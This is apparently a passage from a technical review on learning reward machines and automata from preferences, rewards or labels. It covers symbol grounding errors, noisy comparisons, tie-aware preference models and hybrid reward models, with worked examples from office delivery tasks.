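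This comparison is much more even, because neither model received the automaton or the meaning of the symbols. It is the best evidence here that explicit states help even when the learner starts from raw observations. However, the true number of symbols is a useful hint, and Dewidar and Umili say that knowing it is unrealistic for many real tasks. The automaton was also trained on recorded episodes to predict every reward, while the LSTM apparently learned only through the agent's own training. An LSTM trained to predict the same rewards might close some of the gap. The experiment measured how well agents acted after a set number of episodes, so it doesn't show how many episodes each reward model needed to become accurate.

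Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026), in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, learn the labelling function and the transitions from an expert's behaviour, without any rewards. If the expert behaves differently in the same place after two different histories, those histories must have led to different machine states. A solver then looks for a labelling of the places and a transition table under which the two histories in every such pair lead to different machine states.

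On a 4 × 4 grid where a robot patrols four rooms in order, the method recovered both the rooms and the machine. Histories of up to nine steps produced 414 million pairs to keep apart, and the solver used a random sample of them. A version that picks informative pairs stored only 292,000 and finished in about half the time. But the method requires the expert's exact action probabilities after each history, which human judges don't provide when they compare trajectories. Shehab and colleagues also tested only worlds with 16 cells and had no neural baseline.

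### Right automaton, wrong symbols

The patrol experiment ended with 36 solutions instead of one. They differed only in the names of states and symbols, because the data don't show which room is called B. Renaming is harmless when the learner builds the automaton itself, because the table changes along with the names. But if the designers supply the automaton, the names have fixed meanings, and a grounder can get them wrong even if every prediction is correct.

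The coffee-and-mail task shows how. Suppose the grounder calls the coffee machine "mail" and the mail room "coffee".

| Places the agent visits | Correct symbols | Swapped symbols | Output in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| coffee machine, mail room, office | coffee, mail, office | mail, coffee, office | 1 |
| coffee machine, office | coffee, office | mail, office | 0 |
| mail room, office | mail, office | coffee, office | 0 |
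| office, mail room, coffee machine | office, mail, coffee | office, coffee, mail | 0 |

The automaton treats coffee and mail alike, so swapping them never changes an output, and no number of comparisons could reveal the swap. Symbols are easier to learn when the preference depends on their order. In the plain coffee task, a grounder that swapped coffee and office would read a successful delivery as "office, coffee", and the output would be 0. One trajectory known to be a delivery is therefore enough to rule out that swap.

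Umili and colleagues call such a renaming an unremovable reasoning shortcut if it still fits the data when they include every possible sequence. With five symbols, there are 5⁵ = 3,125 ways to assign a name to each symbol. When the task is to visit two items in any order, 54 of these assignments, including the correct one, leave every reward unchanged. The number falls to 27 when the items must be visited in order, and to 4 when a third item must also be avoided.

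The task with 4 surviving assignments has the same form as coffee delivery with hazards. Two of its five symbols are unused, so the grounder can give each of them either of their two names, which allows 2 × 2 = 4 assignments. The other three symbols are fully determined. The same reasoning gives 54 assignments for the unordered task, because there are 27 ways to confuse its three unused symbols and swapping the items doubles that number.

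Real data don't include every sequence, which allows more harmful mistakes. Suppose all the trajectories people judge end at the first broken decoration, and people rank failed and unfinished deliveries equally. A grounder that mistakes decorations for empty floor then predicts every comparison correctly. If an agent later trains in a building where episodes continue after a breakage, the reward model will give it full reward even if it tramples decorations on the way to the office.

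Even a swap that no data could reveal causes errors when the designers reuse the grounder. If they replace the coffee-and-mail rule with "coffee, then office", the swapped grounder will reward an agent for fetching mail. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) gives a higher-stakes example, in which a car must stop for a pedestrian or a red light and learns to register either one as "red light". The car always stops correctly under this rule. But when a new rule lets it proceed in an emergency if the street is free of pedestrians, it may drive on while someone is crossing.

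Labelling a few pictures is an easy remedy. One correctly labelled picture of the coffee machine resolves the swap, which thousands of comparisons could not.

### Many tasks that share the same symbols

Another remedy is to train one grounder on many tasks, because a swap that causes no errors in one task will usually cause them in another. Pannacci, Fanti and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization*, did this with 10,000 tasks written in temporal logic. They turned each formula into an automaton and connected all the automata to the same grounder. The agent received +1 for completing a task, −1 for making it impossible and 0 otherwise, so it got no reward for partial progress.

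The recurrent baseline also received the formulas. It has a small recurrent network for each proposition and each logical operator, and connects them according to the formula's structure. The table shows average returns over five runs, where 1 means the agent completed every task. In the grid world, the agent saw images, and the layout changed every episode. FlatWorld is a plane with coloured zones.

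| Environment and tasks | Learned symbols, automata | Recurrent modules | True symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, several sequences in parallel | 1.000 | 0.951 | 1.000 |
| Same, longer unseen sequences | 0.999 | 0.430 | 0.999 |
| Grid, sequences with something to avoid | 0.990 | 0.031 | 0.992 |
| Same, longer unseen sequences | 0.767 | −0.016 | 0.745 |
| FlatWorld, several sequences in parallel | 0.999 | 0.903 | 0.999 |
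| Same, longer unseen sequences | 0.991 | 0.805 | 0.998 |
| FlatWorld, sequences with something to avoid | −0.008 | −0.012 | 0.002 |
| Same, longer unseen sequences | −0.207 | −0.250 | −0.175 |

These agents needed almost no extra training to learn the symbols. On the grid, the grounder became accurate within the first 5% of training. In FlatWorld it passed 95% accuracy even on the avoidance tasks, which no method learned to carry out, so poor grounding can't explain that failure.

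The recurrent modules did worse even though they had the same formulas and rewards. This supports explicit task tracking over one recurrent design from 2020, but Pannacci and colleagues didn't compare explicit tracking with an ordinary LSTM or transformer that reads the history. Their grounder also depended on thousands of known rules about the same few objects, whereas a person who compares trajectories usually has one rule in mind, which the learner doesn't know.

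### From rewards to comparisons

Work on classifying sequences of images uses the signal closest to a comparison. In *Time to Reason*, Andreoni, Buliga and colleagues (2026) train a network to recognise symbols from one yes-or-no label per sequence, based on whether the sequence obeys a known rule. In their example, the rule is that a factory must not package a product before inspecting it. These labels can be turned into comparisons in the same way as labels on strings.

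Most earlier systems for this problem compile the rule into an automaton. Andreoni and colleagues instead evaluate the rule's formula directly with fuzzy logic, in which statements can be partly true. Their method matches or sometimes beats the best automaton-based one and handles larger problems. A known rule can therefore help a system learn symbols without being compiled into an automaton.

| Study | What the designers supply | What the model learns | Signal |
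|---|---|---|---|
| Parać and colleagues (PROB-IRM) | noisy propositions | transitions | outcome of each episode |
| Krug and Neider, with a list | candidate tests | choice of tests, transitions, rewards | reward at every step |
| Krug and Neider, with templates | shape and number of tests | borders of tests, transitions, rewards | reward at every step |
| Umili and colleagues | automaton | symbols | reward at every step, shaped by progress |
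| Dewidar and Umili | numbers of symbols and states | symbols, transitions, rewards | reward at every step |
| Shehab and colleagues | limits on numbers of symbols and states | symbols, transitions | an expert's action probabilities |
| Pannacci and colleagues | 10,000 formulas | symbols | +1 or −1 when a task is decided |
| Andreoni and colleagues | one formula | symbols | one label per sequence |

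In the table, the method of Parać and colleagues starts from noisy propositions, and the first version by Krug and Neider starts from a list of candidates. The methods in all the other rows start from raw observations.

These results carry over to comparisons only by analogy, because most of the signals they use contain far more information than a comparison does. Suppose an agent delivers coffee in a trajectory of 100 steps. If the reward changes when it picks up the coffee and again when it delivers it, the learner knows both steps exactly. That is one of 4,950 possible pairs, or about 12 bits of information, while a comparison gives at most 1.58 bits. The reward changes also in effect label one picture "coffee" and another "office". With a comparison, the learner has to work out which of the 200 pictures in the two trajectories made the difference.

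A neural sequence model also has to learn what a coffee machine looks like. In the counting bounds, a network with 10,000 weights needs about 2,200 times as many comparisons as the coffee automaton when both receive the symbols. If both must first learn the same three image detectors, each bound rises by about 670,000 comparisons, and the ratio falls to about 4. The bounds exaggerate what networks need in practice, but the ratio would fall even without the exaggeration. How the model stores its memory matters less when learning to recognise the symbols takes a larger share of the data.

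## What remains of the advantage when the number of states is unknown or the labels are noisy

Even when designers have settled the propositions, the learner still has to find out how many states the automaton needs. This adds only about 60 comparisons to the counting bound on the coffee task, but the bound assumes a learner that returns the smallest automaton consistent with the answers. Finding that automaton can take a lot of computing time, and it may be the wrong one if a few answers are wrong.

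### Ways to find the number of states

Much of the evidence on running time comes from methods that learn reward machines from rewards. A simple approach is to try one state, then two, then three. Xu, Gavran and colleagues (2019), in *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, write a logical formula for each size k that has a solution exactly when some machine with k states reproduces the recorded rewards. A SAT solver tries each formula in turn, and the first solution gives the smallest machine that fits. They prove that an agent which keeps updating its machine this way will eventually act optimally if its episodes are long enough. Their proof requires episodes of 2^(M+1) · (A+1) − 1 steps, where M is the number of environment states and A the number of machine states. For an office grid of 108 cells and a four-state machine, that is about 3 × 10³³ steps,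 whereas the episodes in their office experiment lasted 1,000 steps.

Xu and colleagues also say that SAT solving does not scale to large problems, and they used state merging in their experiments instead. (In the DeepDFA tests, exact search handled 20 states but ran out of memory at 30.) Merging takes time polynomial in the total length of the data, but it may not find the smallest machine, so the proof no longer applies. Their agents still reached optimal policies within 150,000 steps on office tasks and 400,000 in a Minecraft-like grid.

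Other methods fix a maximum size in advance. *Learning Reward Machines* (2021) uses tabu search, which moves from one machine to the best similar machine that it hasn't recently visited, and remembers the best one so far. The search stops after a set number of steps, even if the fit is imperfect. In *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (2025), a search limited to three states found two machines, which differed only in the names of their states.

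Parac and colleagues allow ten states and at most one rule between any two of them. On their two simpler office tasks, the solver took less than 1% of the training time. On the task of visiting four places in order, it took 0.2% on average with perfect detectors. When only 80% of the noisy detector's reports were true, it took 27%, and 75% in the worst run. Mistakes in the data can therefore add more computing time than extra states do. DeepDFA avoids this search by starting with too many states and removing the redundant ones, but it is not guaranteed to find the smallest automaton.

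### What one wrong answer does

State merging recovered the three-state coffee automaton from six words. Suppose the judge gets one comparison of these words wrong and prefers "coffee, office" to "coffee, coffee, office". The other four answers are correct: "coffee" ties with "office", "coffee, office" ties with both of its longer versions, and "coffee, office" beats "office".

In the true automaton, "coffee" and "coffee, coffee" lead to the same state. An automaton that fits the wrong answer must send them to different states, because if they shared a state, adding "office" to each would give the same output. Which automaton the learner returns depends on its method and the rest of the data.

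| Correct answers in the data | Learner | Result |
|---|---|---|
| the four above | exact search | three states, and a second coffee cancels the first |
| the four above | state merging | four states, with an invented third rank |
| also that three coffees alone are no delivery, and that three or four coffees and then the office are | exact search | five states, and exactly two coffees spoil the delivery |
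| also that "coffee, coffee, office" ties with "coffee, office, coffee" | any | no automaton of any size fits |

In the last row, the correct ties contradict the wrong answer, so a search through ever larger automata would never end without a limit. *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies* (2022) gives a similar example, in which a successful run and a run that hit an obstacle produce the same labels but different rewards. With comparisons, a program can catch contradictions before the search by grouping tied items and checking for cycles among the strict preferences.

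A learner can detect wrong answers only if the answers overlap enough to be checked against each other. REMAP's comparisons on the coffee task, about 140 in total, are close to the minimum, so hardly any can be checked this way. If each answer has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that all 140 are right is only 24%. With a 5% error rate, that chance falls below 0.1%.

The traffic experiment of Karagulle and colleagues gives a rough upper limit on people's error rates. Their formula predicted 91% of held-out answers at the pedestrian crossing. No model can predict random mistakes, so these probably affected no more than about 9% of the answers. The same reasoning gives a limit of 23% at the stop sign, though much of that may be the formula's own error.

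At a 10% error rate, REMAP could ask every question 11 times and take the majority answer. That would require 1,540 comparisons, or more than four hours of work, for a 96% chance that every majority is right. By the Angluin–Laird analysis, a learner that tolerates mistakes needs only about 1.6 times as many comparisons at this error rate as it would without errors, so requiring a perfect fit adds many comparisons. Repeating questions also relies on mistakes being independent. A judge who overlooked the coffee once may overlook it again, so asking different people would be better.

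### Leaving some answers unexplained

The alternative is to let the learner get some comparisons wrong but penalise it for each mistake. The comparisons could be constraints in a MaxSAT problem, where each constraint has a weight and the solver minimises the total weight of the constraints it violates.

This makes it harder to find the right number of states. When only 2% of trajectories are deliveries, a learner that tries one state first and accepts 10% errors would stop at one, because calling every pair a tie is nearly always right. Parac and colleagues fix the maximum number of states in advance for the same reason, and rely on their penalty for longer rules to keep the machine small.

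When the number of states is unknown, an extra state is worth adding only if it makes the machine fit the answers sufficiently better. Suppose that all sizes are equally likely beforehand, as are all machines of a given size, and that 10% of answers are wrong, split evenly between the two possible mistakes. Each answer that a machine contradicts then lowers the logarithm of its probability by ln(0.9/0.05), or 2.9. With eight symbols, going from four states to five raises the logarithm of the number of machines by about 21, so the fifth state must explain at least eight answers that would otherwise count as mistakes.

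With that penalty, the wrong answer about two coffees leaves the automaton unchanged, but the learner also loses real rules that affect few comparisons. If broken decorations decide only five comparisons in the data, the learner will treat all five as errors and drop the *failed* state.

Parac and colleagues reduce this risk by giving more weight to examples from rarer outcomes. Without this weighting, the first machine their learner produced captured only the rule about hazards, because a randomly acting agent fails more often than it succeeds. The natural equivalent for comparisons is to give strict preferences more weight than ties.

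The results depend on the total weight of the examples. With totals of 100 or 200, the machines were too simple to solve the coffee-and-mail task reliably. Higher totals gave better but more variable results, and the main experiments used 3,200.

A learner that can ignore examples may fail to settle on an answer. Parac and colleagues construct an example in which the agent has to visit either A or B, and the penalty for adding a second rule is larger than the penalty for ignoring the less common kind of success. The learner then keeps switching between "visit A" and "visit B" as the counts of the two kinds change. But the switches soon become rare, and the hundredth switch takes about 500 million new trajectories.

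Despite these problems, tolerating errors worked much better than requiring a perfect fit. Parac and colleagues compared their method with an exact learner that solved all three office tasks when the detectors were perfect. With noisy detectors, the exact learner's performance fell sharply, and it never converged on the four-place task. The errors were in the propositions rather than the answers, but an exact learner has to fit either kind. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (Corazza, Gavran and Neider, 2025) deals with noise in the rewards themselves. Its constraint-based learner beat existing methods and a naive way of handling noise in two case studies. Neither paper measures how many noisy comparisons an error-tolerant learner would need, because both test their methods on rewards or outcomes.

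A Bradley–Terry likelihood is another way to tolerate mistakes. Each state gets a value, and δ is the difference between the values of the states where two sequences end. The usual formula leaves out ties. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, restate an extension from 1970 that includes them:

P(first preferred) = e^(δ/2) / D and P(tie) = ν / D, where D = e^(δ/2) + e^(−δ/2) + ν.

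With ν = 18, two sequences of equal value tie 90% of the time, and each of the two wrong answers occurs 5% of the time. A wrong answer therefore lowers the log-likelihood by 2.9 relative to a correct one, as in the calculation above. The formula is more realistic for pairs of unequal value. At δ = 10, the judge picks the better sequence 89% of the time, calls nearly all the other pairs ties, and picks the worse sequence about once in 25,000 answers. Maximising this likelihood still requires a search over transition tables, or soft transitions like those of DeepDFA, which tolerated 1% wrong labels well.

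### Pairs that a person cannot rank

Some inconsistent answers arise because the judge is asked to rank outcomes that are incomparable. In the garden example, pollinating two types of flower without starting with tulips (rank B) is incomparable with pollinating only tulips (rank C). If the form offers only "better", "worse" and "equal", the judge has to choose more or less arbitrarily. Repeating the question and taking the majority answer doesn't help, because none of the three options is correct, and an exact learner may soon have contradictory data. Rahmani and Fu avoid this by accepting "incomparable" as an answer, but their learner still requires every answer to be correct.

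Drago and colleagues model all four answers as random. Each trajectory has one utility for each of d objectives, and δ is now the list of differences between two trajectories. Each answer gets a score, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that score:

- For "first is better", the score is half the sum of the differences, and for "second is better" it is minus that amount.
- For "equal", it is a constant α.
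- For "incomparable", it is β + γ√d · sd(δ), where sd is the standard deviation of the differences, so it grows when the objectives disagree.

The garden has two natural objectives, variety and starting with tulips. If each is worth 10 when the bee achieves it and 0 otherwise, the best outcome (rank A) is (10, 10), B is (10, 0), C is (0, 10) and the worst outcome (rank D) is (0, 0). With α = 3, β = 0 and γ = 0.5, the model gives these probabilities.

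| Pair | First is better | Second is better | Equal | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and D | 99.9% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| B and C | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.7% | 98.2% |
| B and D | 73.2% | 0.0% | 9.9% | 16.9% |
| B and another B | 4.3% | 4.3% | 87.0% | 4.3% |

The third row shows a weakness in the model, which predicts that one judge in six will call B and D incomparable even though B is at least as good as D on both objectives. The standard deviation measures how much the differences vary, regardless of whether they have opposite signs.

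Learning such a model is also harder than learning a single score. Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more objectives, no model that behaves sensibly for large differences has a convex training loss, so training can stop at a solution that is only locally best. Their error bound for such a solution includes a term that grows with the share of incomparable answers and does not shrink with more data. For two objectives, they give a procedure that finds the best solution, and the answers determine the objectives except for their names and the scale of the conflict between them. With three or more, infinitely many sets of objectives predict the same answers, and with more than three, the guarantees are empty.

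The paper is mainly theoretical, with an illustration in a grid world, and its model has no automaton. Combining its model with a preference automaton looks straightforward, because each state could hold a list of utilities instead of a rank, as the four garden outcomes do here. The designers would have to choose the number of objectives as well as a limit on the number of states.

### Preferences that no small automaton expresses

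Rahmani and Fu call a preference regular if some finite automaton can represent it. The coffee preference is regular, but a preference for runs in which the agent delivers mail at least as often as coffee is not, because the automaton would need a separate state for every possible shortfall of mail deliveries, and the shortfall can grow without limit. If the difference between the two counts never exceeds 50 in either direction, 101 states are enough, but the counting bound is then about 20,000 comparisons. A recurrent network could in principle store the difference as a single number.

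If the judge simply prefers a larger surplus of mail over coffee deliveries, a one-state reward machine can capture the preference by adding 1 for each mail delivery and subtracting 1 for each coffee delivery. Summing rewards worked the same way for counting office visits.

Smooth movement is difficult for a different reason, because it depends on fine details of the last few moments. An automaton that stored the last speed of each of six joints, at ten levels per joint, would need a million states. Designers can instead add the recent speeds to the environment's state, so that a Markovian reward is enough. They can also define a proposition such as "jerky movement" and subtract a little from the reward whenever it is true, though they then have to choose the threshold for jerkiness.

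Automata and networks fail differently on such preferences. An exact learner without a size limit keeps adding states as new data arrive. A capped automaton works up to a point and then fails abruptly. For example, if the judge prefers more deliveries but the automaton's outputs stop at five, it ranks runs with up to five deliveries correctly but gives six and nine deliveries the same score. A network is more likely to degrade gradually. In the MLRegTest benchmark, for example, the networks' accuracy on random strings fell by 1 to 10 points when the strings were longer than those in training. The automaton's failure is easier to foresee, because a designer can see from its table where the outputs stop.

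A hybrid can combine an automaton's memory with a network's detail by putting a learned score inside each state:

R(τ) = Σ_t f_{q_t}(s_t, a_t),

where q_t is the automaton's state at step t and each state q has its own function f_q. A robot could then earn reward for speed on the way to the coffee machine and for smoothness while it carries the cup. With a single state, this is the ordinary memoryless reward. RLAF's reward model is a hybrid of this kind, with a handwritten automaton.

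As with RLAF, the saving depends on how many weights each state's score f_q has. If each f_q is a weighted sum of ten features, a four-state hybrid with a known automaton has only 40 weights to learn. The automaton's small size hardly matters if each f_q is a network with 10,000 weights. When smoothness matters equally in every state, using one shared score with a small correction for each state avoids learning the same thing four times.

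Flexible scores can also make a missing state hard to detect. Suppose the agents in the data nearly always enter the office by the west door when they have coffee and by the east door when they don't. A one-state hybrid can then predict nearly every comparison correctly by rewarding the west door. Adding the *has coffee* state would improve the predictions too little to offset the penalty for an extra state, so the learner leaves it out. An agent trained on this reward can walk through the west door without coffee. To prevent this, the data need enough pairs in which both agents use the same door and only one has coffee.
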